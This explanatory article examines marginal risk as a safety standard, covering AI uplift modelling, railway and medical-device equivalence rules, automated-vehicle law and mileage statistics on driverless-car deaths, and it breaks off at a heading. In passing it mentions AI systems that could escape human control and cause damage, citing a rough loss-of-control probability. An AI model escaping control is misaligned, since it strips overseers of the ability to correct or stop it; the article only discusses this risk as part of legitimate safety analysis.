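# Marginal risk as a standard for AI safety: judging AI systems against the people, tools and models they replace or add to

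## What does it mean to judge an AI system by the risk it adds?

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds or removes, compared with what would happen without it. Regulators, AI developers and safety researchers use the idea to decide how safe a system must be before people may use it. They could instead estimate all the harm the system may do and ask whether that much is acceptable. The two approaches sometimes disagree about the same system, so it matters which one a law or a company's policy adopts.

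An AI system can replace an existing source of danger or add to the existing ones. A driverless car will sometimes injure someone, but when it carries passengers who would otherwise have travelled with a human driver, it also removes the danger from that driver. Someone who wants to break into a company's network could already try with the help of a search engine. A language model may improve their chances, and it leaves all the existing sources of danger in place.

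### The subtraction

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a method for assessing AI systems that take over existing work, define marginal risk like this:

*marginal risk = risk with the new system − risk under the baseline*

The analyst compares the system with a baseline, such as the same trips with human drivers or the same intruder without the model. A positive result means the system adds risk, a negative result means it reduces risk, and zero means no change. Chen and colleagues treat risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. A system can therefore be better on one and worse on another. For example, a self-driving car might crash less often than human drivers but record everywhere its passengers go.

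*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines the risk of any single kind of harm as its likelihood combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a 1% yearly chance of an accident that injures fifty people gives an expected 0.5 injuries a year.

Absolute risk is the total risk that remains when the system is in use, regardless of what the alternative would have been. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from marginal risk in roughly this way. Older industries often limit absolute risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft maker has to meet this limit even if its aircraft is safer than earlier ones.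 They also cite the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

Risk managers in such industries also separate inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level after them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast both with marginal risk, which many AI developers now rely on. Inherent and residual risk each describe one system, whereas marginal risk can't be calculated until someone chooses a second situation to compare it with. Marginal risk also doesn't show the absolute level of risk, since a fall from 41 injuries to 40 and a fall from 40,001 to 40,000 both count as minus one. Partly for this reason, Ziosi and colleagues worry that absolute risk could rise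 undetected.

### Replacing a danger and adding to one

The car is one of many replacement cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes another, in which an organisation uses pairs of human evaluators to score tenders and wants to replace one member of the pair with an AI system. Over 200 synthetic tenders, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower for the mixed pair than for two humans, so on that measure the marginal risk is slightly negative. Inconsistency is only a proxy for harm, since two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. As with the car, one fallible thing replaces another, so the risk could rise or fall.

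Giving the intruder a language model is almost certain to raise the chance of success or leave it unchanged, because the intruder can still do everything they could do before, including use the search engine. An intruder who trusts bad advice may do worse, but no sensible developer would count on that. For marginal risk to fall below zero, the model would also have to help defenders, for instance by finding flaws in a company's software early enough for its engineers to repair them. A test that gives the model only to attackers cannot measure that effect.

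*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) shows in detail how to estimate the risk AI adds. It breaks the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It estimates all four for a baseline world with little or no AI, then again for attackers who have a model of a given ability.

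An example shows why the separation matters. Suppose that 100 criminals make ten attempts each per year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected damage is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, damage rises to $30 million and the marginal risk is $10 million. If another 50 criminals also start making attempts because of the model, damage reaches $45 million and the marginal risk is $25 million. Researchers run controlled trials to measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with a model than similar people do without it. In this example, a trial that measured only the success rate would miss more than half of the added harm.

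*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven, the estimated total risk with the leading AI systems of the time was above the baseline. These estimates are judgements rather than counts of attacks. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and the researchers used language models playing the part of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

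Some harms could not happen without AI. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control and does damage on its own. Murray and colleagues likewise note that their baseline step applies differently to loss of control. For risks that AI creates, the baseline is zero, so marginal risk equals absolute risk and the comparison does not lower the developer's risk estimate.

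For risks that already exist, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase caused by AI rather than the total risk. They borrow a minimum condition from the law, the "but for" test, under which a harm counts only if it would not have occurred without the model. They add that this test alone would include too many harms, because a widely used technology contributes a little to many events. One remedy they sketch is to count only the direct effects of developing or using a system, which would include misuse by criminals but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

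Developers already use a version of this reasoning to decide which dangers belong in their safety frameworks, the published policies that match safeguards to model capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists the features of a risk that belongs in these frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first is heightened marginal risk, meaning that the model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" such as search engines.

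### Ratios, rates and totals

If a success rate rises from 2% to 3%, it has risen by one percentage point, by a factor of 1.5, or by 50%. All three descriptions are correct, but the last sounds the most alarming. A rise from 20% to 30% has the same ratio but amounts to ten percentage points, so it produces ten times as many extra successes from the same number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues want analysts to state marginal risk as a difference for this reason. They give the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

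A second confusion, between rates and totals, causes more problems in arguments about driverless cars. A rate is harm per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of activity over which the harm is counted, such as miles driven, patients screened or users served. Suppose driverless cars are much safer per mile than the drivers they replace, and everyone travels more because they make travel cheap and easy.

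| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 million miles | 100 | 40 |
| Miles travelled | 100 million | 300 million |
| Total injuries | 100 | 120 |

The injury rate has fallen by 60%, but total injuries have risen by 20%. At these rates, total injuries rise if travel grows by more than a factor of 2.5.

Whether the cars have made the world more dangerous depends on whether people would have travelled the extra 200 million miles without them. If people would have driven those miles anyway, human drivers would have caused 300 injuries in total, and the cars have prevented 180. If people would have stayed at home, the cars have added 20 injuries, along with whatever benefit the passengers got from the trips. So the result depends on a baseline for how much people would have travelled, which is easier to forget, as well as one for how safely they drive.

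Regulators' limits per flight-hour or per reactor-year are also rates, so a country that doubles its reactors roughly doubles its expected accidents, even if every plant stays within its limit. Williams and colleagues argue that accidents involving language models, such as harmful health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users, so a second model that is exactly as risky as the first can still raise the total if it brings in new users. For loss of control, they reason more roughly that if one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double that chance.

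### The choice of baseline

Williams and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues list the same four main baselines.

- The human or incumbent process: the analyst compares the system with people doing the same task, or with whatever procedure it would replace.
- The world at a past date: the analyst asks what the system adds to the tools and knowledge that people had in, for example, 2023.
- The developer's own earlier model: the analyst asks what has changed since the last version.
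- A competitor's model: the analyst asks what the system adds to something that another company already offers.

When a model adds to what people can do, the nearest equivalent of the human baseline is a person working without AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a person succeeds at some harmful task 2% of the time with the internet alone. The success rate is 3% with the best model of 2023, 6% with the developer's previous model and 8% with a competitor's current one. The developer then finishes a new model, and the same person succeeds 8% of the time with it. Even if all these rates are measured correctly, the new model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. It is six percentage points compared with the internet alone, five compared with the 2023 model, two compared with the developer's previous model and zero compared with the competitor's.

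Baselines usually differ most when one leaves out modern AI and the other includes the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these pre-AI and post-AI baselines.

### What a comparison can establish

Much of the appeal of marginal risk is practical. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence to learn from. A comparison can still be informative when both absolute probabilities are uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in ordinary office work. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done on bail, and an approved supplier's faults may take years to surface.

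Comparison helps because factors common to both situations cancel out. In the example of the criminals, we may not know how many there are or what a successful attack costs. If the model changes neither quantity, a trial that finds success rates of 2% without the model and 3% with it is enough to show that expected damage rises by half. The trial does not show whether that increase is ten thousand dollars or ten billion. Calculating the difference that Koessler and colleagues ask for still requires the number of criminals and the cost of an attack, which are hard to estimate.

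The baseline also needs evidence, and often has little. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations seldom measure the risk of their existing processes, and tend to accept them because nothing has gone badly wrong or no better option exists. Murray and colleagues build their cyber baselines from past incident rates, case studies and expert review. To check that the review was more than a formality, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one reviewer in one field.

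Even good measurements vary by chance, and statisticians express this variation with a confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. Suppose two of 100 people succeed at a task without a model, and three of another 100 succeed with it. The difference is one percentage point, but its 95% interval runs from roughly minus three points to plus five. With 10,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless fleet must cover, and how many volunteers an uplift trial must recruit, before the results can be conclusive.

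By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when no true difference exists. In practice, this nearly always means that the 95% interval excludes zero. The difference is significant in the larger study but not in the smaller one. The smaller study still does not show that the model is harmless, because its result is also compatible with a rise of five percentage points, which would more than triple the success rate. A significant difference may also be unimportant, since a large enough study will detect even a trivial one.

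With the paired tender evaluators, for example, a gap of 0.2% is less than half a tender if each of the 200 tenders counts once. That is far too small to tell a slightly safer process from a slightly riskier one.

Some intervals in this field come from expert judgment rather than a sample. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. The range reflects the expert's own uncertainty. Consulting more experts may not narrow it the way recruiting more volunteers narrows the interval from a trial, because the experts may disagree.

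## Which safety laws already use the replaced system as their yardstick?

Safety rules for railways, medical devices and road vehicles already compare new systems with older ones. The railway and medical rules predate modern AI and have been used for decades, with at least one well-documented failure. The rules for automated driving are much newer, and several had not come into force by December 2026.

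### Railways: at least as good overall

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". As *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) defines it, a new system must be no more dangerous than a comparable system already in use. A city planning a driverless metro line would compare the line's estimated risk with that of a similar line that has drivers. GAMAB therefore requires the marginal risk to be zero or negative.

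The word "globally" means that engineers compare totals. Suppose the existing line injures ten passengers a year, eight in collisions and two at the doors. Automation cuts collision injuries to three, but nobody watches the platform anymore, and door injuries rise to five. The total falls from ten to eight, so the new line passes, even though door injuries more than double. A rule that covered each hazard separately would block the line until someone fixed the doors.

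Few new systems are better in every respect, so a rule that allows such trades permits improvements that a stricter rule would block. However, GAMAB gives no separate protection to the passengers caught in the doors, who may not be the ones collisions used to injure. The result also depends on how much of the system is assessed together. An engineer who assessed the doors alone would reject them, while one who assessed the city's entire transport network might hardly notice three extra injuries.

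GAMAB can't be applied where no equivalent system exists, and EU law does not require it. Railway companies in the EU must follow a common method when they change the network, as Risktec's *CSM-RA and EN 50126* explains, while suppliers of railway equipment usually follow a technical standard, EN 50126. Castellani (2017), a training course for the French railway SNCF, sets out three ways to show that a risk is acceptable under the common method. The company can apply an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar reference system, or estimate the frequency and severity of accidents directly. The method also includes an independent assessment.

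Railway engineers have two other principles that they can apply without an existing system to compare against. One is minimum endogenous mortality, which caps the risk from a new system relative to people's background risk of death. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, roughly 5 to 15, for which engineers usually assume 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The fraction is small because people use many technical systems at once, and each adds some risk.

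The other is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this principle, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost too much for the safety it adds. English courts have held since 1949 that a company may stop only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A chart in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) places an ALARP region between unacceptable and acceptable risks. The British nuclear regulator's two limits mark the edges of a similar region. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* applies the principle more widely, treating the removal of unnecessary risk as a duty even where the risk already complies with the limit.

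These principles can give opposite answers about the same railway. Suppose a regular passenger's yearly risk of death is 1 in 20,000 on an old line and 1 in 50,000 on its replacement. The replacement passes GAMAB easily, but its risk is twice the mortality cap of 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the risk is 1 in a million on the old line and 1 in 200,000 on the new one. The new line is well under the cap but fails GAMAB, because it is five times as dangerous as the old one. In either case, the new line fails ALARP if the operator has not fitted a cheap sensor that would prevent most of the door injuries, even if it passes both of the other tests.

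### Medical devices: equivalent to something already on sale

In the United States, most medical devices that need regulatory review reach the market through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also supply evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Most submissions do not require a clinical trial.

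The FDA may clear a new medical device by comparing it with an older one, called a predicate, whose safety no regulator ever assessed. Congress let devices already on sale before the Medical Device Amendments of May 28, 1976 stay on sale without a safety review, and these devices can serve as predicates. A clearance letter for a shoulder implant (FDA, 2023), for example, refers to predicates "marketed in interstate commerce prior to May 28, 1976".

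A device cleared through 510(k) can also serve as the predicate for the next one. Suppose each new device is 2% more likely to fail than its predicate, a difference too small for a manufacturer's tests to detect. After twenty steps, the newest device is 49% more likely to fail than the original, although every comparison showed no problem. In practice, the changes are more often in kind than in degree. One device has a new material, the next has a larger diameter, and a third combines the cup of one predicate with the stem of another.

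The best-known case is the metal-on-metal artificial hip. Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball in a plastic cup, but here both surfaces are metal and can shed particles into the surrounding tissue. The manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed a second operation within five years. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of a metal-on-metal hip, then their predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. Manufacturers could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so a hip could be new as a whole even if each of its components had a precedent. GAMAB has the opposite weakness, since it checks the total and can miss a part that has become worse.

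Biomet's *510(k) Summary* (2004) for another metal-on-metal hip, the M2a/C2a cup, claims equivalence to earlier Biomet devices, including K993438 and K003363. The K stands for a 510(k) submission and the next two digits for the year, so these devices dated from 1999 and 2000 and had themselves reached the market by comparison with earlier ones. The FDA closed this route for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, when it began to require full premarket approval, for which a manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

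The hips show that a long series of favourable comparisons can end in a dangerous device. Patients and surgeons learned of the danger after the device was in use, from a registry that counted failures. But one bad implant among many thousands of clearances does not prove that the process usually fails, and requiring a full trial for every redesigned screw would delay useful products.

Nearly all medical AI in the United States has come through the same process, 510(k) clearance. Of the 1,430 devices on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled products at the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) had been cleared this way, according to a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. By its update of 4 September 2026, the list had grown to 1,614 entries, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*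 (2026).

RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, summarised an earlier study of the evidence behind 903 of these devices, 877 of which went through the 510(k) process. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the manufacturer stated that it had done no clinical performance study.

These products are judged against an earlier product, which does not have to use AI. A company selling software that spots strokes on brain scans generally does not have to show that a hospital does better with the software than with its radiologists alone. Two such programs can also score equally well on a set of test images but miss strokes in different patients, so a doctor who has learned one program's weaknesses may be unprepared for the other's.

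### Automated driving: which human driver?

A driverless car replaces a human driver, and people vary widely in how they drive. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. One rule would allow automated systems to be licensed only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which engineers now usually call a positive risk balance. This is slightly stricter than GAMAB, which a system can satisfy by being no worse than the one it replaces.

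The commission compares automated driving with human driving as it actually is, including drunk and tired drivers, so in effect the standard is the average driver. It proposed no figure. Its rules make public authorities responsible for licensing and monitoring the systems. They also limit trading one person's safety for another's, because those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The rules are recommendations and have no legal force of their own.

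#### Great Britain

British law holds automated vehicles to a higher standard than the average driver. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The safety of authorised vehicles should be "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". Their use should also make road safety in Great Britain better "than it would otherwise be".

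The first aim compares one driver with another, and the second compares the whole country's roads with and without automated vehicles. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. If driverless taxis were as safe per mile as careful drivers but drew most of their passengers from trains, which are far safer than cars, more people would get hurt.

"Careful and competent" is an existing legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Courts use it to decide whether someone drove carelessly or dangerously. It describes how a person ought to drive, and nobody keeps accident statistics for the people who always drive that way, so there is no benchmark rate of harm for the new system to beat.

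The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of the statement, places the careful and competent driver above the average one, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three yardsticks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, with vehicles required to be safer overall. Everyone who replied to the Commissions wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

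The draft contains no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government considered one but gave reasons against it. Early fleets will be too small to yield statistically significant results, and collision rates vary between types of road. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures would also be available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

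The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer overall. This is plausible where automated cars replace average drivers and people don't travel much more than before. Tests of behaviour can't confirm it, though, because a car can pass every test an examiner thinks of and still make rare mistakes that no human would. The Act therefore also requires the transport secretary to monitor the fleet and publish a report every year.

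Two of the draft principles limit how vehicles may be compared with human drivers. Under the sixth, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a safety gain for passengers could not simply offset a loss for cyclists, as it could under GAMAB. Under the tenth, data about human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

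The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes, and developers gather the evidence in simulations, on test tracks and on public roads. Section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves some room for judgement, since it defines safe travel as travel "to an acceptably safe standard" and requires the secretary to have "particular regard" to the principles.

None of this was in operation in December 2026. Section 2 of the Act had not come into force, and the consultation had closed only on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the Act. The UK government plans to have the secondary legislation ready by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

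#### The European Union

The EU's rule is already in force, but it covers only fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, and cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires them to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". As under GAMAB, the comparison covers the overall risk, and no increase is allowed. The baseline is an ordinary vehicle of the same kind, so an automated shuttle bus has to be at least as safe as a bus with a driver, which may be a harder test than matching a private car.

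The manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets the requirement. It also chooses the criteria for success, but must take into account any available accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology. The EU rule therefore treats good driving as one of several considerations, while the definition itself refers to manual driving in general. National approval authorities then check the manufacturer's argument through "targeted spot checks and tests".

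A footnote suggests an absolute figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The Commission derived it from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it reflects the safety record of the vehicles being replaced. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this leads to the same absence of unreasonable risk.

A rate per hour sets a stricter limit per kilometre for faster vehicles. The suggested rate allows five deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle averaging 20 km/h, but only one for a coach averaging 100 km/h. The rate is also very hard to check. Most vehicles under the regulation fall within a scheme that permits at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would total about 5.5 million hours a year and, at the suggested rate, cause roughly one death every two years.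 Even a fleet several times more dangerous could therefore have no deaths in its first year.

When the regulation was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argued that public authorities should set the acceptable level of safety. It also wanted the rule to count serious injuries as well as deaths and to become stricter over time. A comparison with manual vehicles becomes stricter by itself if ordinary cars get safer, for example through automatic braking, but the figure in the footnote stays the same until someone changes it.

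The regulation also contains requirements that do not depend on how well people drive. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap of 1,500 for self-parking cars alone, limited them to 30 km/h and required them to "avoid all collisions" with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests. A strict absolute rule is much easier to impose in a car park, where a car can nearly always stop in time, than on an open road.

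#### The United Nations

Many countries take their vehicle standards from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members extend well beyond Europe. The forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

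Both use the good driver as their yardstick. The British consultation quotes the draft regulation's general concept, under which an automated system's safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN rules set no single figure that a vehicle must reach. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Session reports that accompany UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

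So the manufacturer must prove that its vehicle drives as well as a driver whom the rules do not describe in numbers. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that the United Kingdom proposed on this point in May 2026. Manufacturers would have to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would achieve. They could build a model of a reference driver and compare the vehicle with it, or list the behaviours of a good driver and test for those. For systems that keep a car in its lane, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of the driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Without a common method, two manufacturers could meet the same requirement using quite different definitions of a competent and careful driver.

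Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, it takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global technical regulation depends on national legislation. Canada, for example, must still write it into domestic law, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including how it might relate to any future American rules.

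## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver?

The most direct evidence of a driverless car's safety is its record on the road. But it needs a very long record to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do, because human drivers seldom kill anyone. In the United States, 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet could drive tens of millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than the average driver.

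### A fleet with no deaths

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance, r, of causing or suffering a death in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of completing n miles is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly

*chance of no deaths in n miles = e^(−rn)*

where e is about 2.718 and rn is the number of deaths to expect. Statisticians call this the Poisson model. At the human rate, we would expect 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles, and the chance of none is 34%. So a clean record over that distance proves little, since about a third of fleets that were no safer than human drivers would have one.

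To reject the human death rate with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so many miles without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. If r is the human death rate per mile and n is the number of miles, that chance is e^(−rn). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the fleet must drive about 3/r miles. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. The 95% confidence level means that a fleet only as safe as human drivers would pass this test one time in twenty, not that a fleet that passes is 95% likely to be safer.

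*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, made this argument well known. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Even 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) added that 10,000 cars could cover that distance in six weeks. But a company is unlikely to have 10,000 cars on the road before the public is riding in them.

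Even a much safer car may fail this test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

### Deaths during the trial, and small improvements

One death in 275 million miles would not show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the human death rate would have at most one death over that distance about 20% of the time. To show that, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles with only one death. With two deaths the distance rises to 578 million miles, and with three to 711 million.

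These figures hold only if the tester decides in advance how many deaths to allow. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs, so it extends the trial to 435 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) rules out such extensions for this reason, and notes that a dangerous event may force the developer to change the system and start a new test. The paper uses the same no-event formula, which also appears in the car industry's safety standard ISO 21448.

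Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so a fleet that expects 100 deaths will often have 90 or 110. A 20% margin at 95% confidence requires a count of about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

Proving a modest improvement takes even more miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, it must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. That difference of 25 is only two and a half times the usual random variation of about 10. If the true improvement is 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed.

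Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for reported injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To rule out the human rate, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

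A regulator could ask for less by using a non-inferiority test, which a new method passes if it is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. If the regulator allowed a death rate up to 20% above the human one, the fleet that is really 20% safer would need about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion. But a fleet slightly more dangerous than human drivers might also pass.

These figures are all based on a fixed, exactly known human death rate, but the rate changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it then rose from 1.11 to 1.37 around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and was about 1.34 in 2022. At 1.34, a fleet would need only 224 million miles without a death, so it could pass sooner because people were driving worse.

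### Waymo's record so far

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance in the no-death calculation. At the current pace of more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), the total would reach roughly 360 million by early December.

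Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars in about 127 million miles and reported that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park and the collision threw him into the path of another car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), which reviewed 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, mentions no other death.

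Waymo's public comparison does not list deaths separately, so the count through June could be higher than two. If it was still two, the fleet had slightly fewer deaths than the three expected at the national rate. That difference could easily be due to chance, since a fleet with the human death rate would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's death rate runs from about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from a twelfth of the human rate to two and a half times it. If the count stayed at two, the fleet would need to drive 578 million miles in total to rule out the human rate.

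In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death falls outside both the period and the five areas that Waymo's total covers. If a later total included Dallas, it would count this death, and the required distance would rise to 711 million miles.

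Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, drew a less favourable comparison from the earlier figures in Zipper's article. Two deaths in 127 million Waymo miles is one per 64 million miles, whereas Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. But at the national rate we would expect 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, which is hardly different from two. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because when two human drivers collide and someone dies, the national rate spreads one death over the miles of both cars, while Raifman's calculation counts the whole death against the Waymo's miles alone.

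Leaving out the deaths for which Waymo was not responsible would bring its count to zero, but the human rate would then also have to leave out deaths in crashes that a driver was involved in but did not cause. If that halved the human rate, the number of miles required without a death would double to 550 million, and Waymo would still be well short.

Raifman, Waymo and Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, agree that the fleet has driven too few miles for a conclusion about deaths alone. Koopman expects a clear comparison at around 2 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 22 deaths over that distance, so a driverless fleet would have to cause 13 or fewer to be shown safer at 95% confidence. Two billion miles would therefore be enough to confirm a large improvement but not a small one.

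Less is known about other companies. According to IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, those in the United States release few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to. The Chinese service Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but Understanding AI reports that the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Without both mileage and crash data, nobody outside these companies can calculate a death rate.

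### Learning sooner

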